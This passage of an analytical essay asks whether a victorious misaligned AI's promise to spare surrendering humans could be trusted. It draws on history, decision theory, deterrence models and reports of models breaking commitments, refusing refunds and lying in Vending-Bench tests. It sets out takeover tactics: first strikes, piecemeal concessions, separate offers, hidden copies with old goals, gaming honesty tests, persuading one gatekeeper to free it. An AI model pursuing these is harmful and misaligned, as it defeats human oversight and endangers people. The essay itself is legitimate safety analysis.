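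The crown had also shown how to take away a parliament's independence without abolishing it. In the 1680s it issued new charters to many of the towns that elected members. Only one of the 104 members those towns then elected belonged to the Whigs, the party that opposed the king. An AI could similarly leave a human parliament in place and choose its members.

Scholars disagree about how much the settlement of 1689 changed. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, contrasts North and Weingast's account of deliberate design with Friedrich Hayek's view that the settlement merely summarised earlier developments. Murrell calls the English Bill of Rights insignificant in the paper's subtitle. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* examines the same question. If Hayek was right, the written limits recorded a shift in power that had already happened,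 so an AI couldn't reproduce their effect by signing a similar document. On either view, the crown needed Parliament's money and had reason to fear its anger, whereas a victorious AI wouldn't need humans' money or have reason to fear their anger.

### Votes that outlast a revolt

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that fear of revolution led nineteenth-century elites to give the vote to poor people who would use it to tax them. The poor could threaten a revolt only from time to time, so they knew that the rich might stop paying once the danger had passed. With the vote, the poor could keep taxing the rich even when they could no longer threaten a revolt.

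To take invented numbers, suppose the rich can give the poor at most 10 a year and a revolution is worth 40 to the poor in total. A payment next year is worth 0.9 times as much to them as the same payment today. The danger of revolt returns each year with probability *q*, and the rich pay only when it does. Their promise to the poor is then worth

10 + 10*q* × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 + 90*q*.

This reaches 40 only if *q* is at least one third. If the danger returns less often than that, the rich have to offer votes, which are worth 100 because the poor can then collect 10 every year. (*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the proposition in which they state this threshold.)

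A surprising implication is that people who are frequently able to revolt have less need of the vote, because the rich will keep paying them anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote. People who had surrendered to an AI would hardly ever be able to revolt. Their *q* would be close to zero, so the AI's promise to keep paying them would be worth little more than the first payment.

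Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the rich can't take the vote back, arguing that excluding people becomes harder once political parties have formed. But France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup in 1851.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Workers of the World, Unite!* finds strong support for it in Europe between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat. But Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined all cases of democratization from 1800 to 2015 and found that theories of deliberate choice, including this one, could help explain at most about a third. In more than two thirds, rulers who were trying to keep power seem to have lost it through their own mistakes, such as calling a vote they wrongly expected to win. An AI much more capable than people would probably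 make fewer such mistakes.

Votes also gave people influence over a state whose soldiers and officials would generally carry out an elected government's orders. A human vote on the AI's decisions would bind the AI only if its machines carried out the result.

### Giving up the guns

The end of a civil war looks more like a surrender to an AI, because at least one side usually has to disarm and live under a government that its enemy may control. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. Most of the other civil wars ended when one side was wiped out, driven away or forced to give in.

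Walter blames the period of disarmament. A group that hands in its weapons can't defend itself if the other side cheats, and it can't enforce the rest of the agreement. Negotiations always succeeded when an outside power guaranteed the terms, whatever the two sides had been fighting about, and usually failed otherwise. Outside powers may prefer to guarantee the agreements most likely to last, so this pattern may exaggerate how much a guarantee achieves. Either way, people negotiating with a victorious AI would have no stronger outside power to guarantee the terms.

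Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons without a firm security guarantee. It had inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union, including about 1,900 strategic warheads. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. By mid-1996 Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia.

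The memorandum set no penalty for a breach. It required the signatories to consult one another if questions arose about their commitments. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, they had to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Keeping the warheads might not have protected Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to make the weapons usable. Still, the memorandum confirmed Ukraine's title to its territory as part of a bargain in which it gave up a possible means of defending that territory. (Libya, too, received its written assurance only after it had given up its nuclear programme.)

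### How much retaliation would be enough?

People might therefore insist on keeping some way to hurt the AI. Its data centres would then be a hostage, meaning something it values that they could destroy if it broke its promise. Let *G* be what the AI gains by eliminating people, *L* what it loses if they retaliate successfully, and *p* the chance that they succeed. The promise holds while

*p* × *L* ≥ *G*.

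If *L* is 500 and *G* is 50, *p* must be at least 0.1 to deter the AI. People wouldn't have to be as powerful as the AI, because even a one-in-ten chance of such a large loss could be enough.

But *p* has to be the chance of success *after* the AI has struck first, at a time of its own choosing. A thousand missiles are no deterrent if the AI can disable them all beforehand. *p* is likely to fall as the AI improves, and in this example it halves every year.

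| Year | *p* | *p* × *L* | *G* | The promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 200 | 50 | holds |
| 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 50 | holds |
| 2 | 0.1 | 50 | 50 | just holds |
| 3 | 0.05 | 25 | 50 | lapses |

The AI could also reduce *L* by building backup data centres. If that lowered *L* to 250, *p* would have to be at least 0.2, and the promise would lapse a year earlier.

People might not notice when this happened. Goldstein points out that biological and chemical weapons may not harm machines, that there have been no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and that people may be overconfident. If people put *p* at 0.3 and the AI put it at 0.05, people would feel safe while the AI prepared to attack. An AI that overestimated people's weapons, however, might leave them alone.

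Even a working deterrent may not prevent small breaches. People may let a theft go if punishing it would hurt them more than the theft did, as in the first case of Thompson's model, and they are unlikely to start a devastating war over one island. The AI could take back its grant piece by piece, perhaps beginning with the sites where people keep their weapons. A conspicuous boundary of the kind Schelling described would make this harder. An attack across water, unlike a gradual advance on land, shows unmistakably that an agreement is over.

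### Why a deterrent invites attack

The AI would also have to worry that people might use their weapons when it had done nothing wrong. They might act on a false alarm, or a new government might decide that the AI was too dangerous to tolerate. Let *a* be the chance that people will someday make a successful unprovoked attack. If the AI eliminates them first, it avoids that danger as well as gaining *G*, so the condition becomes

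*p* × *L* ≥ *G* + *a* × *L*.

If *a* is 0.05 and the other numbers stay the same, *p* has to be at least 0.15 instead of 0.1. Even if the AI gained nothing else from killing people (*G* = 0), it would do better to attack whenever *a* was larger than *p*.

The most dangerous deterrent is one that works well in a surprise attack but poorly after the enemy has struck. Nuclear missiles in known locations fit this description, which is one reason nuclear powers also hide missiles in submarines. People would need weapons that the AI couldn't find, even as its sensors and its skill at searching improved.

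If people expected *p* to fall, they would also be tempted to use their weapons while the weapons still worked. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power. An AI that expected people to reason this way would raise its estimate of *a*, which would give it more reason to strike early itself.

### Grants that distance might protect

A grant is irrevocable only to the extent that people can stop the AI from taking it back. If they can, the AI hasn't completely won, and their remaining power is what protects them. If they can't, the grant is only another promise. Similarly, if the AI gives up some of its capability, that protects people only until it can rebuild what it gave up.

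Distance might offer humans some protection. The AI could keep the Earth and let people leave for another star, or it could leave and let people keep the Earth. The nearest star after the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to get there. An attack would be slow to arrive, and people might see it coming.

But a faster AI could catch people who had a long head start. If people left at a tenth of the speed of light, they would be 10 light years away after a century. An AI that then set out at half the speed of light would catch them in 25 years. The people would also need the AI's permission to leave, and possibly its help to build the ships. The expansion of space is accelerating, so two groups that travelled far enough in opposite directions would eventually be unable to reach each other. That would take billions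 of years, and the AI could attack at any time before then.

Dispersal would make people harder to wipe out completely. Suppose they lived in 20 hidden settlements and the AI had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one settlement survived would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the AI would destroy 18 of the 20 on average, so most people would die even if humanity survived. If the AI's chance of destroying each settlement rose to 99%, the probability that any survived would fall to about 18%. The chances also might not be independent, because one good method of detection could reveal all the settlements at once.

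An AI might be discouraged from attacking if it knew that a few settlements would probably survive, especially if the survivors could retaliate or build a rival AI. But that danger would also give the AI more reason to search for the survivors.

### Too cheap to bother?

An AI might leave people alone because killing them wasn't worth the trouble. By the estimates quoted earlier, sparing them would take very little of its resources. But that won't protect people if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, the AI has no reason to give up even that much.

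But killing people also takes some effort. Thompson assumes that an AI gains more by ignoring people who produce only enough to live on than by robbing them, because it has better uses for the energy, computing power and attention that robbery would take. By this reasoning, a generous grant could put people in more danger, because it would give them something worth taking.

To see how this interacts with deterrence, let *C* be the effort needed to eliminate people. The AI attacks if *G* + *a* × *L* is greater than *p* × *L* + *C*. In these invented cases, *L* is 500 and *C* is 3.

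| People's position | *G* | *a* | *p* | AI's gain from attacking | AI's loss from attacking | The AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They own almost nothing and have no weapons | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | ignores them |
| They own a region and have a few weapons | 20 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 40 | 28 | attacks |
| They own a lot and have a strong deterrent | 50 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 75 | 203 | leaves them alone |

People in the middle row are in the most danger, because they have enough to attract an attack but not enough to deter one. People with a strong deterrent could move into that row as the AI grew and *p* fell.

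The people in the first row are safe only while *C* is larger than *G*. Better machines would reduce the effort of killing them, and if *C* fell from 3 to 1, the AI would attack. *G* may also grow. People with no weapons today might build another AI in 50 years, so eliminating them could be worth more to the AI than their land. The AI could prevent this by watching them closely, but that also takes effort. A faint wish to keep people alive might be enough to make it watch them rather than kill them.

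If people survived only because killing them took too much effort, the AI might not make the effort to protect them either. Waste heat from its factories could make the Earth uninhabitable even if it never decided to kill anyone.

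## Could an AI be the kind of agent that keeps its promises?

Some people keep a promise even when they could safely break it and would gain by doing so. If an AI had such a character, people who surrendered to it would not need weapons or distant witnesses to stay alive. In the 1980s, philosophers debated whether such a character could be rational, and three of their thought experiments closely resemble the AI's situation.

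### Three puzzles about keeping one's word

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man whose car has broken down in the desert. A stranger could drive him home in exchange for a reward, which he can pay only after they arrive. The man always does what is best for himself, and he knows that he would gain nothing by paying once he is home. He can't lie convincingly, so he can't persuade the stranger that he will pay, and the stranger leaves him there. Philosophers call this puzzle Parfit's hitchhiker.

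The AI in the promise game is in the same position, except that it needs people to disarm instead of needing a ride.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire forbids tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet. A machine detects their intention at midnight and the money arrives in the morning, so they never have to drink the toxin. But they know that by the afternoon they will have no reason to drink it, and Kavka argued that someone who knows this can't sincerely intend to. An AI might similarly want to mean its promise but be unable to, because it can foresee what it will have reason to do after winning.

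David Gauthier was more hopeful. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares a "straightforward maximiser", which does whatever benefits it most at each moment, with a "constrained maximiser", which cooperates with those it expects to cooperate even when it could gain more by cheating. Constrained maximisers can do better overall because others are willing to deal with them, but only if others can recognise them.

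Suppose a cheat gets 1 from a cooperator and leaves the cooperator with 0, while two cooperators get 2/3 each and two cheats get 1/3 each. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than cheats when they recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If only a tenth are, they must recognise each other more than eleven times as often as cheats fool them. Constrained maximisers therefore need to be better at telling who is honest when they are rarer.

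### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The man in the desert fails because he chooses one act at a time, and once he is home, the ride no longer depends on whether he pays. He would do better if he could choose a policy in advance and stick to it. A policy of paying if rescued gets him home for the price of the reward, while a policy of not paying leaves him in the desert.

Some newer decision theories recommend acting on the best policy even after the moment for choosing it has passed. Wei Dai proposed one, updateless decision theory, in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares published another, functional decision theory, in 2017. An agent that follows functional decision theory treats its choice as the result of a calculation that the driver has already done to predict what the agent will do. If the result is "don't pay", the driver got the same result and didn't give the agent a ride.

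Critics reply that a man who is already home is richer if he keeps his money, and that keeping it can't put him back in the desert. Defenders answer that people who reason like this seldom get home in the first place. Both are right, because the critics are judging the act of keeping the money, while the defenders are judging the kind of agent who would keep it. Nobody knows whether a powerful AI would care about the payoff of each act or about what kind of agent it is.

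Gauthier later suggested a test, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), that is easier for promises to pass than threats. Roughly, a plan passes if carrying it out leaves the agent better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The rescued man's plan to pay passes, because he is alive. Carrying out a threat that has failed doesn't pass, because it only adds to the loss. An AI that has avoided a war and gained everything except the Earth is in the same position as the rescued man, since it is better off keeping its promise than if it had never made one.

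### How accurate would people have to be?

Choosing a policy of honesty pays only if other people can predict it. Suppose people test an AI before they release it or lay down their weapons, and the test gives the right answer with probability *p*. They then release a promise-keeper with probability *p* and a promise-breaker with probability 1 − *p*. Let the prize be 1, and let *k* be the share of it that the AI gives up by keeping its word. A policy of keeping the promise is worth *p*(1 − *k*) to the AI, and a policy of breaking it is worth 1 − *p*. Keeping it pays when

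*p*(1 − *k*) > 1 − *p*,

or equivalently when *p* > 1/(2 − *k*).

| Share of the prize given up (*k*) | How accurate the test must be (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 0.91 |
| 0.5 | above 0.67 |
| 0.1 | above 0.53 |
| 0.01 | above 0.503 |
| one billionth | above 0.50000000025 |

The last row uses the high end of the earlier estimate of how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity. Even then, an AI that reasons this way would keep its promise if it faced a test only slightly more accurate than chance.

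People can also be much more cautious than the formula implies. If they release a promise-keeper with probability *a* and a promise-breaker with probability *b*, keeping the promise is better for the AI when *a*(1 − *k*) > *b*. Even if people released only 1% of promise-keepers and 0.1% of promise-breakers, an AI would still have reason to give up almost 90% of the prize.

But at *p* = 0.5, keeping the promise is always the worse policy. It is worth 0.5(1 − *k*), which is less than 0.5 however small *k* is. This is the situation of an AI that can pass the test whatever it intends, because its policy doesn't affect its chance of release. It could reason flawlessly about policies and still betray people, since the best policy towards anyone who can't tell whether a promise is sincere is to promise and then cheat. *Honorable AI*, a plan by a forum writer who signs as Kaarel, anticipates a blunt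 version of this objection. The AI may see the people offering it a deal as something like a rock with a message promising enormous wealth to anyone who says yes.

The argument also depends on how the AI thinks. After it has won, it must still choose as if people had not yet decided whether to release it. It must believe that their decision depended on what it would actually do, not only on what it said. It must also consider the bargain fair, because an agent that honoured every promise would invite others to extort promises from it. If people had missiles aimed at the AI's data centres when it promised to spare them, it might decide that the promise was extorted.

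People would also have to keep testing AIs. If the test worked so well that every AI became a promise-keeper, people might stop testing, and AIs would then have no reason to keep their word.

All this assumes that *p* measures people's accuracy with the AI in question. As with the lie detectors described earlier, a test that works on today's models might be no better than chance with an AI that has learned how the test works.

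### Searching for an honourable AI

An AI that kept its word as a matter of character would do so even if people couldn't predict that it would. Kaarel proposes finding or making one. It would have to be about as intelligent as a human, able to improve itself fast enough to take over the world, and reliable enough to keep a promise in extreme circumstances. People would offer it half the universe. In return, it would destroy all attempts to build human-level AI for 1,000 years, disturb human life as little as possible, and leave for its own half. If it agreed, they would let it act freely and grow more capable.

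Dishonourable AIs would also say yes, so the answer doesn't show whether an AI is honourable. People would have to judge its character before making the offer. Kaarel still wants the promise because even most honourable AIs wouldn't be especially kind to people if they hadn't promised to be.

Kaarel describes one way such a character could work. Suppose an agent never lies and can turn itself into one that will carry out a given plan. When people ask whether it will carry out the plan, it would rather truthfully say yes than say no, so it first turns itself into an agent that will.

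The main argument for the plan is that honour is a more natural trait than human values. Kaarel imagines picking a creature of human intelligence at random from all the planets where one has evolved, and guesses that the chance it is honourable enough is at least one in ten billion. A commenter suggested somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten million. Kaarel thinks the creature is far less likely to share human values, because those values depend on countless details of human history, and that even creatures very like humans on a planet very like Earth would build a future without us.

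Even at these odds, the search would be difficult. If one creature in ten billion were honourable and the test wrongly passed one dishonourable creature in a billion, it would pass about ten dishonourable creatures for every honourable one. Kaarel would look at a candidate's record and read what it had written for its own kind about cases like Parfit's hitchhiker. But a candidate that suspected outsiders were searching for honest minds would have a reason to fake both. Kaarel doesn't recommend training AIs to pass tests of integrity, expecting that nearly all of those that looked honourable would not behave honourably when it mattered.

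Kaarel has many doubts about the plan, starting with whether humans would qualify. It seems to require a person who would keep such a promise to strange aliens, and Kaarel can't name anyone more than 90% likely to make the promise and keep it. There may be fewer than 100,000 suitable people alive, possibly fewer than 100. Kaarel couldn't honestly make the full promise either, but might be able to promise not to kill the aliens. The plan also needs much more time than competing AI companies are likely to allow, and Kaarel doesn't think Anthropic could come close to carrying it out during a race.

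In the comments on the post, TsviBT questioned whether a wise agent *should* keep such promises. TsviBT thinks that someone who had promised part of the universe to aliens who eat babies, and later became powerful enough to take it back, would probably be right to do so. TsviBT generally keeps promises to other people, but mostly because of caring about them, not because of a theory of rational choice. Kaarel replied that it is useful to be able to say truthfully, "I will be honourable to you even if you can't predict me", because others will then make offers. TsviBT answered that similar minds find it much easier to be honourable with one another, so their sincere talk about honour is little evidence of how they would treat very different minds. A misaligned AI might find human values as repugnant as we find those of the baby-eating aliens.

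The plan would be of limited use to people facing the AI in the data centres. Kaarel's AI is still in a box, so people can discard it and look for a better one. The AI in the data centres has already escaped, so people would have to deal with whatever character it had.

### An accident of evolution

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned AI probably wouldn't have a sense of honour. They compare honour to the curiosity that leads people to enjoy murder mysteries. A capable AI will explore when that is useful, they argue, but it doesn't need to enjoy exploring. It will likewise cooperate when that is useful, without feeling bound to continue once the benefit has ended.

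In their view, humans feel bound by promises because evolution gave them a general dislike of cheating, which was easier to produce than an instinct to cheat only when it was safe. They note that the result is odd in some ways, since some people have chosen death over dishonour, which does little to spread their genes, and not every culture expects people to keep promises to strangers.

Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would arrive at the same shortcut. Even if developers trained an AI on examples of kept deals, they expect that it would end up wanting something strange, with about as much connection to keeping deals as ice cream has to having children. (Evolution gave people a taste for rich food because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and people went on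 to invent ice cream.)

They and Kaarel disagree less than it may seem. Odds of one in ten billion are good compared with the odds of getting human values by chance, but very poor for anyone who has to trust the first AI they get. Kaarel also says the odds could be far worse for AIs that learn mainly by playing with mathematics and technology. Their main disagreement is about whether people could find or raise an honourable mind, given enough time.

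Neither account fits language models very well. They learn first from human writing, which is full of people keeping promises and condemning those who don't, so they may start much closer to human honour than a mind chosen at random would, though they could also learn to write about honour without becoming honourable.

### Rewriting its own goals

An AI may be able to change itself so that it *wants* to keep the promise, an option that Kavka's billionaire ruled out. In the promise game, the AI gets 99 for keeping its word and 100 for breaking it. If it added a dislike of killing people that lowered the payoff for breaking its word to 95, it would become a restrained AI. It also wouldn't want to reverse the change after winning, because that would lead it to kill people, which it would now dislike.

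Whether the AI would gain from this depends on what people can see. The table shows how well each choice serves the AI's original goals.

| | People resist in any case | People comply in any case | People comply only if they see a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps its old goals | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| The AI rewrites its goals | 70 | 99 | 99 |

In the last column, even an AI that chooses one act at a time would rewrite its goals, because doing so gains it 29 points. In the other two columns, rewriting them gains it nothing and may lose it a point. The AI therefore has a reason to change its goals only if people can recognise the change and have not yet made up their minds.

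An AI could cheat by keeping a hidden copy of itself with the old goals, or by changing its goals in a way it knew would wear off as it became more capable.

An honest AI might still break its promise because it manages changes to itself badly. Kaarel suspects that most people, if given powerful ways to improve themselves, would soon wreck their characters and might come to see their friends and families roughly as they used to see ants. Kaarel thinks a careful agent could avoid this, at least for a while, and that changing oneself in small steps is much easier than building a new mind that treats one well. But the promise would have to survive every step, possibly over more than a million years of the AI's own experience.

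TsviBT doubted that humans could rewrite themselves in this way, and suspected that a more competent mind wouldn't need to because it could make its commitments visible by other means. That might work between two such minds, but humans would still have to understand what the AI was showing them.

### Models that are told what they promised

Researchers can check whether training on human writing has produced reliable promise-keepers, though current AI systems can't show what a superintelligence would do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six games with groups of three to five players. In one game, each player decides whether to volunteer for a task. A volunteer gets nothing. The others get $1 each if anyone volunteers, and lose $5 each if nobody does. The researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced,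 instructed it to maximise its payout, and asked what it would actually do.

The models broke their announced commitments in about 57% of cases. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B, a small model, to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 at 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 57%. When the models could gain by breaking a commitment, they did so about 73% of the time if it didn't harm the group, but only 38% of the time if it did.

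Another model then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken commitments. For most of the tested models, the reasoning usually gave no sign that the model recognised it was breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues interpret this as unthinking pursuit of the payoff more than deliberate deceit. People who had disarmed would be no safer with an AI that forgot its promise to spare them than with one that had lied.

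The researchers assigned every announcement, so the models never made these promises themselves. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. An experiment on humans, cited by a commenter on *Honorable AI*, gives some reason for doubt. Charness and Dufwenberg (2010) found that people were more generous after making a promise in their own words, but not after making one by ticking a box. The 57% may therefore have more to do with how little an assigned promise means than with the models' character.

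### Refunds from a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, lets models make promises of their own. Each model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500, buys stock from suppliers by email and receives refund requests from customers. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

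Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told a customer with an expired Snickers bar that it would refund the money, then decided not to. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* quotes the model's explanation that "every dollar matters". Inc. reports that the refund would have been $3.50 and that the model ended the year with about $8,017.

Later models behaved in quite different ways. The balances below are averages from runs in which each model worked alone.

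| Model | What it did about promises and refunds | Average balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Promised a refund and didn't pay it | $8,017 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid $655 in refunds in the Arena and broke two agreements with rivals | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paid $8.54 in refunds in the Arena and broke eleven agreements with rivals | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused refunds, but took no part in price-fixing | $9,235 |
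| GPT-6 Sol | Sold stock that it had promised to withdraw | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |

The refund totals come from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, and the counts of broken agreements come from TechFeed, a Japanese news site. TechFeed also reports that Opus 4.6 made false promises of refunds, while Opus 5 made none but ignored complaints that deserved a refund. A model that stops making promises will break fewer of them, which is more honest than making false ones but doesn't help the customer.

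The broken agreements are harder to judge. According to TechCrunch, cited in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. An honourable business wouldn't have joined a price-fixing scheme, and customers gained when this one collapsed. Opus 5's conduct towards a rival, Kimi K3, looks worse, because it dropped an agreement between them and said nothing about it for a week while Kimi K3 lost out to cheaper competitors.

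Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the results for the newest models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or made the number up on purpose. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it took about 21% off the prices it had been paying and told a supplier that its last distributor had charged the lower prices. In the Arena, it considered price-fixing about thirty times and refused every time, so the same model can evidently be strict about one rule and careless about another.

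GPT-6 Astra is the most encouraging case because it made the most money without lying, which shows that a model can be both honest and good at business. But honesty may have cost Astra very little in this game, so its record doesn't show what it would do if a lie were worth far more.

### From $3.50 to the Earth

These tests give several reasons not to rely on an AI's honour, although none of the tests involved a takeover. Opus 4.6 broke its word over $3.50 when its instructions, as quoted by Claude World, were to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". A misaligned AI would be pursuing its own goal instead, and would have much more to gain by breaking a promise.

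The character of Anthropic's models also changed between versions. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 28 May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but showed none of the deception that Andon Labs had found in earlier Claude models. Twelve days later, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) described Anthropic's next model as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour. If a model like Opus 4.8 had promised to spare people, a successor like Fable 5 might have decided whether to keep that promise.

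Andon Labs also suggests that models don't like to think of themselves as bad, so they find excuses for what they do. An AI that wanted to see itself as honourable might find a reason why its promise to people no longer applied. An ambiguous word like "live" would give it many ways to do so.

Different tests of the same model can also give different results. TechFeed notes that only days before Andon Labs published the results above, Anthropic had reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models. Anthropic used standard audits, whereas Andon Labs put the model in a competitive business. Both results may be accurate, but people considering surrender would need to know how an AI behaves once it has won, and neither test resembles that situation.

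The vending machine was simulated, and some models may have known it. They might treat real customers better, just as people who cheat in a video game don't necessarily cheat at work. TechFeed quotes Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs as replying that nobody has established that models separate simulations from reality the way people do.

Tests in which people offer models a deal have so far examined the people's honesty rather than the model's. When Greenblatt and Fish offered Claude 3 Opus money for causes of its choice, the researchers were the ones who had to pay later. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that in 2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers to users who promised it $2,000, and that some users had no qualms about making the offer without meaning to pay. They consider such false promises wrong whether or not the model is conscious.

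A closer test would reward the model first and then give it a tempting, apparently safe chance to break its promise. Researchers could raise the stakes to see when it did. But they couldn't raise them to the level of a real surrender, and a very capable AI that planned to break its word might recognise the test and keep every promise in it.

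## Could people be convinced although nothing binds the AI?

An AI with no sense of honour and no penalty to fear might still get people to believe its promise. A long talk with it could leave them more confident of surviving without giving them any better reason to expect to survive. Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, distinguishes justified from unjustified increases in confidence.

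Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that the AI in the data centres is restrained, which means odds of 1 to 19. When the AI does something, they can multiply those odds by how many times as likely a restrained AI is to do it as an eliminator. A promise to spare people leaves the chance at 5%, because both kinds of AI would make it. If the AI does something that restrained AIs do four times as often as eliminators, the odds become 4 to 19 and the chance rises to 4/23, or about 17%.

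| How much more often restrained AIs send the signal | Chance that the AI is restrained |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 5% |
| 4 times | 17% |
| 19 times | 50% |
| 171 times | 90% |

(Eliminators copy any signal that is worth its cost to them, which pushes the multiplier back towards 1.)

The rule also applies to the experience of being persuaded. A negotiator might start at 5% and come out of the talks feeling 60% sure. If an eliminator would have left her just as sure, the feeling is no evidence and she should go back to 5%. That would be hard, because the AI's arguments would still seem good to her.

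### How little belief a surrender needs

People might comply even if they expect the AI to kill them. Someone who cares only about staying alive does better to comply whenever complying offers a better chance of survival than resisting. If resisting offered a 1% chance, people's initial 5% confidence in the AI's promise would be more than enough.

The AI can therefore get people to comply by making resistance look hopeless. Violence would do this, but it also damages trust. Cebul and colleagues describe research by Max Abrahms on terrorism, which found that attacks make a group's threats more believable but also make people doubt its promises of restraint. The AI might accept that loss of trust. Suppose people see a 5% chance that the AI will keep its promise and a 10% chance that resistance will succeed, so they resist. An attack that cut the first number to 3% and the second to 1% would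 make them comply, even though they would trust the AI less.

Desperation can also distort judgement. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a buyer considers paying $8,000 for a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The price makes sense only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that the buyer gains nothing by convincing himself that he has no other option. Having no alternative can make a bad bet worth taking, but it doesn't make the car more likely to work.

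### When resistance needs company

So far each person has had a fixed chance of surviving by resisting. In a real conflict, that chance would depend on how many others resisted. Suppose that humanity has a 40% chance of winning if enough people fight, and that a victory saves those who complied as well as those who fought.

| A person's chance of survival | Enough others resist | Too few others resist |
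|---|---|---|
| The person complies | 40% | 3% |
| The person resists | 40% | 1% |

Complying is never worse than resisting here, and is sometimes better. If everybody reasons this way, everybody complies and has a 3% chance of survival, when together they could have had 40%. The exception is anyone whose own choice decides whether enough people resist, such as the government of a large nuclear power, which should compare the 40% chance if it resists with the 3% chance if it complies.

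An AI would have good reason to make separate offers, perhaps promising to spare only the first countries to give in. It wouldn't need to convince most people. If resistance needs 60% of the population and 65% are willing to resist, the AI has to win over only slightly more than one in thirteen of those willing.

An AI that wants to get out of a sealed computer may need to convince only one person. If 100 people could each release it, and each independently had a 3% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would give in is about 95%.

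### Reasons to resist at worse odds

Many people care about more than their own survival. Someone who thinks life under the AI would be worth only a quarter as much as a free life should count the 3% as 0.75%, and would therefore prefer a 1% chance of winning. A parent who would refuse if only their own life were at stake might comply for their child's sake. Someone who thinks mainly of later generations would place little value on a promise that the AI was likely to keep for only 50 years.

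It also matters whether people can change their minds after complying. Suppose resisting today gives them a 5% chance of survival, and they think there is a 3% chance the AI will keep its promise. If complying means giving up every weapon, they should resist. But if they could comply and keep enough weapons for a 4% chance of surviving a betrayal, their chance of survival would be 3% plus 4% of the remaining 97%, or about 6.9%, so the same promise would be worth accepting.

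An AI could exploit this by asking for a little at a time. People who think resistance has a 20% chance of succeeding, and the AI a 5% chance of keeping its promise, would refuse to surrender. But they might agree to a series of small concessions, each of which lowers their chance of winning. Once that chance fell below 5%, surrender would be their best option, even though they trusted the AI no more than at the start.

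### How far AI systems shift beliefs

Researchers have measured AI persuasion mostly on political questions. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 if they had disagreed at first.

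The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the position they heard argued, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

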